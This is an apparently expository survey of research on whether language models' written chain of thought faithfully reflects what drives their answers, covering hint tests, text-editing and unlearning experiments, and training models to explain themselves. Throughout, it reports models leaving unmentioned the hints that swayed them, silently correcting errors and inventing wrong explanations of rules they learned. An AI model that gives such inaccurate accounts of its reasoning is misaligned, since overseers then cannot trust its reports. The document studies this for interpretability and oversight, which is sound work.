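Instructions did not reliably help. The researchers told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between users' messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated decisions became more common for users' messages, which is not much of an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

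### Causes that nobody planted

A hint-based test measures whether a chain of thought mentions one cause the researchers already know. A model that mentions every hint could still leave out other influences, such as the order of the options, an association from its training data or a rough estimate of a sum, without lowering its acknowledgment rate. Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava regard many such omissions as incompleteness, and their faithful@k measure suggests that models mention hints more often when they have a larger computing budget.

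A planted hint is also unusually easy to report. It is a sentence in the prompt, so the model can copy it into its reasoning. Crediting the hint doesn't require privileged access, because an outside reader who saw the answers with and without it could identify the same cause. The model has no text to copy when its answer depends on a feature for numbers ending in 6 or on thousands of training documents.

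Gema and colleagues cite a method by Iván Arcuschin and others (2026) that automatically detects parts of an input that change a model's decisions without appearing in its chain of thought. Researchers can use it to look for causes that they didn't plant or guess in advance, but only causes that are in the input.

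## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A chain of thought can mention a hint without affecting the answer, or omit the hint and still contain the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by changing its text and having the model answer again.

### Changing one chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several such tests and ran them on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to say what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%. In short, the model wrote:

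1. 30% of Huhulians own a television.
2. 24% of those people own four or more.
3. 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%.
4. The answer is D.

| Change to the text | If the model still answers D | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after sentence 2 | The model can multiply without writing it down | The answer depended on the later sentences |
| Put an error in sentence 2 | The model ignored the sentence, or noticed the error and corrected it | The answer followed the text |
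| Replace it all with dots | The model didn't need the words, but may have used the extra computation | The words mattered |
| Reword it | The exact wording didn't matter | The wording carried hidden information, or the new version changed the meaning |

Lanham and colleagues tried the second change on this question. With 20% in place of 24%, the model continued from the error and calculated 6%, which was not an option. It then chose C, 4.67%. They say the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The question still gave the correct figure of 24%, so the model had followed its own text rather than the question.

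The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the reasoning more than answers to any other set except the algebra problems, but the reasoning raised their accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

With dots in place of its written reasoning, the model was no more accurate than when it wrote nothing, so its improvement came from the words in the reasoning. This test is harder to interpret for newer models, because they can do useful computation while processing filler tokens such as dots.

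### Unlearning a step

If someone deletes a sentence from the text, the model may still find the same fact in its weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove what the sentence states from the weights themselves. For the Huhulians, this would mean training the model until it was much less likely to write that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, then asking the question again without any written reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had probably been using that calculation. (The researchers chose factual questions for their own tests, because arithmetic is harder to unlearn.)

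They tested four small open models on up to 250 questions from each of four datasets. For each sentence of reasoning, five rounds of training lowered the probability of its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. The training changed only one table of weights in each MLP, where models seem to store facts, and a penalty kept the model's output on other reasoning steps close to normal. The sentences became 19–72% less likely on average, depending on the model and dataset. The models still gave the same answers to about 95% or more of 20 other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

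Unlearning a sentence changed the answer for 22–71% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it changed the answer more often than inserting an error into the text did. For Llama 3 8B on difficult school science questions, unlearning changed 40% of the answers and inserting an error changed 16%.

Tutek and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. When an answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have a second route to the same answer, as in the OR system. But stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.94, so the rates partly reflect how strong the unlearning was.

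Unlearning also differs from the other methods because it tests whether the model used the knowledge in a sentence, which the model could have done without writing the sentence. A changed answer shows that it used that knowledge. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, so it didn't need the text to reach any of those answers.

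### Measuring each sentence

In 2026, several groups measured how much individual sentences of reasoning affect newer models' answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. Removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time when it judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and 8.8% of the time on school mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 4.8%. Basu and Chakraborty call most of this reasoning decorative.

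Removing one sentence at a time does not detect redundancy. In the Huhulian text, sentence 3 repeats the percentages and sentence 4 states the answer, so the model could lose any one sentence and still answer D. Two independent lines of reasoning are enough for this, because removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore mistaken when they reply that redundancy could explain GPT-5.4's 0.1% only if the model had at least 1,000 such lines.

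Some models trained by reinforcement learning to reason showed much larger effects, including 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on both tasks. The o4-mini figure is doubtful because, when given a review and one sentence of its reasoning, the model repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched about half the time. The program that read the answers may have failed to recognise most of them, which would also have inflated the 88%.

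Cutting off the reasoning after each sentence in turn removes any later conclusion that the model could copy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three open models on mathematics, logic and graduate-level science questions. It includes only cases where the reasoning clearly made the model more confident in its answer. Often a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest and came after 43–68% of the text, depending on the task. In Google's Gemma 4 26B, the largest jump came after only 13–23% of the text. The models then kept writing, often in language that suggested doubt or checking.

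Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard competition problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged after errors before the jump | Answer unchanged after errors after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The paper concludes that the text after the jump has little or no influence on the answer. That seems too strong, since errors there still changed 28% of the answers when half the numbers were wrong. The comparison also favours the paper's conclusion, because the later text was cut off when errors were put in the earlier part, so the model had no correct working to recover from. A check that finds no error also leaves the answer unchanged, though it might have changed the answer if there had been an error.

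Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step by letting the model write the rest of its reasoning again, 50 times from each point. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, the step's effect is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the share of new continuations from s that reach the model's original answer, and Q is the share after adding a. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model questioned its setup had no effect. A later step that sounded much the same exposed a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. Steps that clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points were rare. They made up about 2% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems with its longer "thinking" mode switched off.

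A step can have no effect by this measure and still be logically necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right every time it starts again. Each step scores zero because the model would have written an equivalent one anyway. A high V at the start also doesn't mean the model already has the answer, because every new continuation includes written reasoning that the model may have needed. This qualification applies to the problems that Du and colleagues describe as "effectively solved before the response begins", where the chance of success is high throughout the response. They found that thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24% to 61%.

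Readers can't easily tell which reasoning steps matter. In Tutek and colleagues' study, people's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step. Du and colleagues trained language models to find the important steps from the text. For correct answers, these models scored 0.065–0.10, while a perfect detector could score at most 0.51–0.64 because of measurement noise. They did much better on incorrect answers, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model's activations distinguish important steps from removable ones, even before the model writes the steps that follow.

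### The dispute over incompleteness

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, argues that nobody should treat written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. The argument has four parts:

1. A transformer works out an answer along many routes at once.
2. A text puts one sentence after another, so it can describe only some of what happened.
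3. Experiments confirm the mismatch. Models leave out hints that changed their answers, and they make errors in the text that they silently correct.
4. A faithful explanation must give all the relevant causes, so written reasoning alone isn't enough.

Zaman and Srivastava accept the first two points. But because such compression always leaves something out, they conclude that a missing hint shows only that the text is incomplete, and that calling it false requires other evidence.

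The Oxford paper makes completeness part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava keep the two apart, so their disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. The Oxford paper also accepts that a text can give enough insight for a particular task without matching the computation one-to-one. Both sides want researchers to check written reasoning with other methods. Their substantive disagreement is about how much the hint test proves.

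Compression is a good reason to leave out thousands of small contributions. But a long chain of thought has plenty of room for a sentence about a hint that changed the answer, so compression is a poor reason to omit it. Compression also doesn't fully explain silent corrections. The Oxford paper describes a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. The text leaves out the correction, but it also includes a result that the model didn't use.

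Zaman and Srivastava tested their view on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, using three kinds of hint. These were a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts did not credit it. The researchers then ran two of the other tests on those texts. In many settings, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and the figure was 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares. Making that model unlearn a step changed the answer in at least half the cases the researchers could test. Results varied between models, and Gemma's were better on the dots test than on unlearning.

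The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Some texts in the failed group may therefore have credited the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated both tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions didn't change.

### How a hint acts through the text

These tests show that many of the texts mattered, but not whether they passed on the influence of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let x be the question and c the text that the model writes for it. With the hint added, these become x′ and c′. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

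direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Both are averages over many questions. Here is an invented example:

| Question | Text | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 45% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35. The last row matters most because the text still makes the model more likely to give the hinted answer, even though the model no longer sees the hint and the text doesn't mention it.

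With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata, which gives the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. But with metadata, the text from a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

So the text was often more than a justification added afterwards, but this doesn't make it a good explanation. Suppose a note in the Huhulian question suggests option B, 24%. The model writes that the question asks only about television owners, and answers B. Without that sentence, it would have answered 7.2%. The answer depends on the sentence, but the sentence presents the mistake as a misreading of the question when the note led the model to it.

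Zaman and Srivastava could call this text incomplete, since the misreading did lead to B. Yet someone who relied on the text would try to fix the wording of the question and leave the note in place. The Oxford paper similarly distinguishes a text that affects the answer from one that is faithful. A text can also accurately describe a step that the model didn't need to write down. For example, a model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 in its activations and then write out the multiplication.

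### Asking for more samples

If a model leaves out a hint because it has to be selective, it might mention the hint when it answers the same question again. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k texts credits the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled texts that end in the hinted answer, c is the number of those that credit the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. The result is an average over questions. Suppose 2 of 10 texts credit the hint. There are 120 ways to choose three texts, and 56 of them include neither of the two that credit it. The chance that at least one of the three credits the hint is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, compared with 0.2 for a single text.

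Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 texts for each question. With the professor hint, faithful@k rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose for any of these three models. Only Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, and it improved most with the professor hint. The researchers suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as something worth acknowledging.

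Faithful@k rises with k whenever some texts credit the hint and others don't, whatever the reason, but they take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. They argue that if mentions were random, the measure should grow similarly for every hint, but different starting rates are enough to produce very different curves. If each of 16 texts has a 20% chance of crediting a hint, the chance of at least one mention is 97%, compared with only 15% if each has a 1% chance.

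More importantly, a reader who gets only one explanation from Gemma doesn't benefit if the model would have mentioned the professor in another. For that reader, the relevant number is faithful@1. The higher values are useful to an auditor who can generate and read 16 texts, though even 16 texts from the small models would rarely reveal the metadata or the black squares.

### Why hard tasks may need the text

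The tests of joining facts showed that a model can do only a limited number of steps without writing them down. If a task needs more, the model has to write down some intermediate results, and readers can then see at least part of the work.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning, using sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The more numbers there were, the more often the written reasoning changed the answer. Larger models depended on it less than smaller ones did on the same sums, so the dependence varies with how hard a task is for the particular model.

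Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at different points and compared three ways to predict the final answer: making the model answer immediately, applying a probe to its activations, and asking another language model to read the text so far. On general knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the model reading the text could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, though they matched more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Stopping once the probe was confident shortened the reasoning by up to 80% on the general knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

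Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than difficulty. But they excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which may have removed much of the contrast that Boppana and colleagues measured. Du and colleagues' results also suggest that difficulty matters. On hard competition mathematics, nearly every response had at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer. Such responses were less common on easier problems.

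What a model can answer from memory also varies with the language of the question. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four small models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly required knowledge, this changed 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. Questions that mainly required reasoning showed no such trend across languages. The researchers conclude that models rely on the written reasoning when they can't recall the answer. The models produced usable answers only 35% of the time in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English. But among questions with usable answers in both languages, the replacement changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9.

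Even so, on a hard task a model needs to write out only the necessary calculation. A hint can make that calculation unnecessary, which may be why Anthropic found that models failed to mention hints more often on harder questions. Du and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal stories. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer was 58% without a hint and only 15% with a hint that favoured one side.

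## Asking and training models to explain what they have learned

Besides reading a model's chain of thought, researchers can ask it directly how it does a task. They can check its account most easily if they taught it the task themselves, because they then know the rule behind the right answers, even if they don't know how the network applies it.

### A rule learned from examples

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Emil Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a task with two tables. The first table assigns numbers to Greek letters, and the second assigns colours to numbers. The model is given two letters and has to name a colour. For example, if alpha is 3, beta is 11, 8 is blue and 14 is yellow, the right answer is blue, because 11 − 3 = 8. A model that added the numbers would answer yellow.

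The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the models had to learn it from examples. Every example used different tables, so the models could not memorise the colours, and they had to answer without writing any reasoning.

Ryd and colleagues then asked each model to justify an answer it had just given and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the real rules, judged the replies. Both models improved at the task, but they could not give a correct reason for their answers and made up wrong ones. Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 described a method that gives the right sum, whereas these models could not state the rule that leads from the letters to the colour.

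The researchers also tried three other tasks.

| Task | What the models learned to do | How they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Put 4–8 numbers in increasing order | Could state the rule, but not reliably |
| Hot Square Capture | Choose a good move in an invented board game | Gave wrong rules |
| Chess | Find the first move in a puzzle | Gave wrong or barely readable reasons |

In Hot Square Capture, each player has one piece on a board of 16 squares. A player can capture only when moving from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number. The square a1 is hot (1 + 1 = 2) and a2 is not. One incorrect explanation was that the square between the two pieces had to be hot.

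One of the unreliable sorting explanations was that the model ordered items by length and then alphabetically. For positive whole numbers, this gives the same order as sorting by size, so no sorted list of them could show that the explanation was false.

Letting the models write out their reasoning did not enable them to state the rules. In another run, Ryd and colleagues trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning and let them reason in writing before each move. Both learned to play, but what they wrote about the rules was incoherent. Before training, both had said that they did not know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them. One commenter on the post found this unsurprising, because a model would not earn a higher reward by writing that it knew the rules.

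### Why the models may have failed

The models may have had no general rule to report. Ryd and colleagues noticed that the models often learned tasks very narrowly. For example, a model that could sort a list was notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted one. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, so a model could learn a good move for each without learning about hot squares. Such narrow learning is less likely in the colour task, because the researchers tested the models on tables unlike those in training.

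Training on chess also damaged the models' ability to explain anything. After long training, they tended to answer questions about chess with moves. Without ordinary conversations mixed into the training data, they completely lost the ability to justify a move. A bad explanation of a chess move may therefore show only that the model can no longer write about chess. Both models are small, and larger ones might do better.

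The successes are doubtful too, because a model can guess a simple rule. When the researchers changed the colour task from subtraction to addition, the trained model often stated the rule correctly. They later found that the model had guessed addition about as often before any training. Sorting in increasing order is just as easy to guess.

Another commenter offered a speculative explanation for why models can describe some dispositions learned from examples, such as a taste for risk, but not this subtraction. Many texts describe people who like risk, so a model that learns to make risky choices may also learn to write as such a person would. Because hardly any text describes someone who turns symbols into numbers and subtracts them, the model may learn that rule without linking it to how it describes itself.

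### Reporting decision weights

Models did much better when they had to report how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. In *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 characters. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

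score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ is the value of the first attribute, such as ceiling height, and ω₁ is its weight. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

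| Model that reports the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same model, also trained to report other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' scores show that common sense was little help in guessing the weights. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The question was also easier than in the colour task because the prompt named the five attributes and the models only had to fill in the numbers, while a model that has learned to subtract has to come up with the operation itself.

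Training also helped with new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could use common sense to guess what Jean Valjean would look for in a breakfast cereal. Even for the main result, Plunkett and colleagues note that they did not test whether the models observe anything about themselves, and that learning the choices may simply have taught the models to give matching descriptions.

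### Predicting one's own answers

A model's report on its own workings can be true even if the model has no privileged access, meaning no advantage over outside observers in describing those workings. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this advantage in *Looking Inward* by having two models predict the behaviour of one of them.

A typical question is to predict the second letter of the answer the model would give to a prompt. If the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount" and the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on such facts about itself, and they trained GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama. They then swapped the roles, training each model on facts about GPT-4o, and tested both models on new types of prompt.

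| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%, even with more training examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

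They suggest that the model silently works out what it would answer and then finds its second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer texts, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't write a whole story in its activations before answering.

The advantage also disappeared for a question closer to explaining a decision, which was whether the model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

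Song, Hu and Mahowald raise a more general objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Two models with different training data or designs may be bad at imitating each other. A model could then predict its own behavior better than another model could predict it, even if neither model introspects.

### Training on the results of interpretability tools

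Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about their activations as well as their outputs. They first used interpretability tools to find the correct answers, then fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of examples. There were three kinds of question:

1. **What kind of text activates this feature?** The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and the correct answers were labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically generated descriptions. The researchers inserted the feature's direction into the question in place of a word's embedding, and the model had to describe it. For a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".
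2. **How would the output change if someone replaced part of an activation?** To find out, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" and patched in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed and what it changed to.
3. **How would the answer change without the hint?** The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, then removed the hint and ran it again.

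The researchers trained both a copy of a model and a different model to explain the original. In the table, the scores for features are a judge's average rating out of 100, and the other scores are the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Question | Model explained | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Itself, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
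| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hints | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access, but the results for each kind of question could also have a more ordinary explanation.

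For features, the advantage may come from a shared format. The rest of Llama can already use a direction from Llama's activations, while Qwen must first learn to translate it. Llama 3 8B, a separate model with very similar activations, scored 77.0, no worse than Llama 3.1 8B did on itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn the translation from scratch, and 74.1 when given a translation trained in advance. Li and colleagues also think that similar activations matter, though this was not the only factor. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions explained the original Gemma better than the original explained itself, scoring 57.1 against 43.5.

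The models could predict many patching outcomes without reading the activation. When Li and colleagues left the activation out of the question, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9. The outcomes also followed regular patterns. In the test data for Llama, patching the subject's last token in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases. A model could learn that pattern as a general fact about such networks.

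When asked how a hint affected its answer, a model can respond by working out what it would say without the hint. Qwen should be better than Llama at predicting Qwen's answer because Llama knows and misremembers different things. This would be privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense, but it wouldn't require the model to observe how the hint affected it.

Errors in the tools' answers also limit the training. Li and colleagues examined 100 feature descriptions that received the lowest rating. Only about 27% were clear mistakes by the trained model, while over 40% were rated low because of vague or incorrect labels. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" but was labeled as standing for technical terms about computing. The trained model correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the judge gave the description no credit.

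### Explanations that follow changes in behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so its explanations may soon be out of date. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by always explaining the original model. In June 2026, *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the model giving the explanations is also the one being explained.

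The researchers asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without a hint, and trained it on correct answers about its original behaviour. A second part of the training discouraged changes in its ordinary answers:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in the ordinary answers

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. For example, it might have originally answered A with a hint and B without it, but now answer B in both cases. The correct explanation of the original model would be that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B, while for the current model it would be that the answer stays B.

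On new questions where the two differed, the explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time. The researchers call this introspective coupling. They also found it in two other tasks, with match rates of 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The effect disappeared when they set λ to 0, which let the model's behaviour change much more.

To check whether the current behaviour had simply become easier to predict, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. The copy gave the correct explanation 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. Both had the same design and started from the same weights, so Song, Hu and Mahowald's objection about comparing unlike models is much weaker here.

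The model could also explain behaviour that it had learned separately. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. In 90.5% of cases, it could still say how the hint affected them, and it scored 79.8% on nonsense questions it had never seen. Another model, which had not learned the nonsense answers, explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

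The model probably explains its answers by reusing the computation that produces them. When Guo and colleagues patched activations at different layers and positions, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 after training, compared with 0.20 before. This fits Binder and colleagues' idea that a model predicts its behaviour by working out its answer. Reuse would also explain how the explanations could stay up to date, since a change to the shared computation would affect both the answer and the explanation.

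When the researchers deliberately added wrong explanations to the training data, coupling appeared only if at least about 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour. They also found some evidence against their account of when coupling appears. Each model learned to explain only one kind of influence, so broader training might not work the same way.

### Rewarding faithful explanations

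A model may be able to detect an influence without mentioning it in an explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tested detecting and mentioning influences separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

They added a word to a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model says that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave it out. The reward for reinforcement learning was

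r = 1 if the explanation mentions the word and the word changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise r = 0

Half of the added words changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the word would earn the reward only half the time. The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, which would be 0 for either strategy. If a model mentioned 40 of 50 words that changed the answer and 10 of 50 that didn't, the correlation would be 0.6.

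Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to reply yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. The correlation between their replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when explaining an answer, these models often still wrote that the word had no effect. With the reward, the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

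The researchers also tried biased hints, such as a teacher's opinion. They report identical scores on these hints for ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), so one method's scores may have been copied from the other's by mistake. Llama scored 0.18 on biased hints after training only on random words, a small sign that it had learned something general, but Qwen showed no such effect.

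It is also unclear how well the explanations describe the trained models. Cheah and colleagues decided which words were influential by testing the models before training, and did not measure how much training changed the models' decisions. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to name a false cause but may leave out useful context.

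Success with planted causes may not carry over to other causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. Karvonen's team therefore built a system that looks for strange behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Training models to predict the results of such edits also helped them with prompts from new sources and with planted hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful, gave mixed results.

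### Access or a better theory

Training could help a model use information about itself that outsiders lack. It could also teach the model more about how language models generally behave, for example that they often follow hints on hard questions. Another model could learn this from the same examples, so the basic test is to give both models the same training and see whether the one being described has an advantage.

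Results conflict on whether models have special insight into themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did not always outperform other models at it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their word choices are) than that of other models. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, do, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they will behave.

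Guo and colleagues' comparison of the changed model with a fresh copy best separates the two possibilities, because both copies should be equally good at learning a theory. The changed model did about 10 percentage points better, which suggests that it had better access to its own current behaviour.

A model can have access to its behaviour without having access to the process behind it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. A model that decides whether a film review is positive uses its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. Similarly, a model can predict its answer by computing it, without representing how it does so.

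A stricter test would use two copies that give the same answer in different ways. One copy could learn directly that Martin Odersky created Nadia's favourite programming language. The other could learn only that her favourite language is Scala, and would have to combine this with what it had already learned about Odersky. Researchers could confirm the difference by replacing the Scala features in each copy, as they did with Texas and California, then ask each copy whether it had used one fact or two. Both would answer "Odersky", so neither could work out how many facts it had used by predicting its own answer.

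## Translating activations into sentences

Li and colleagues could train models to describe activations because interpretability tools had supplied the correct descriptions. For most activations, nobody knows the correct description. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that doesn't need one. It turns an activation into a few sentences of English, turns the sentences back into an activation, and scores the sentences by how closely the new activation matches the original.

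### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model:

1. The target model stays frozen. The researchers run it on a text and save its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
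2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z of four or five short passages without seeing the original text.
3. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ(z) of the original activation.

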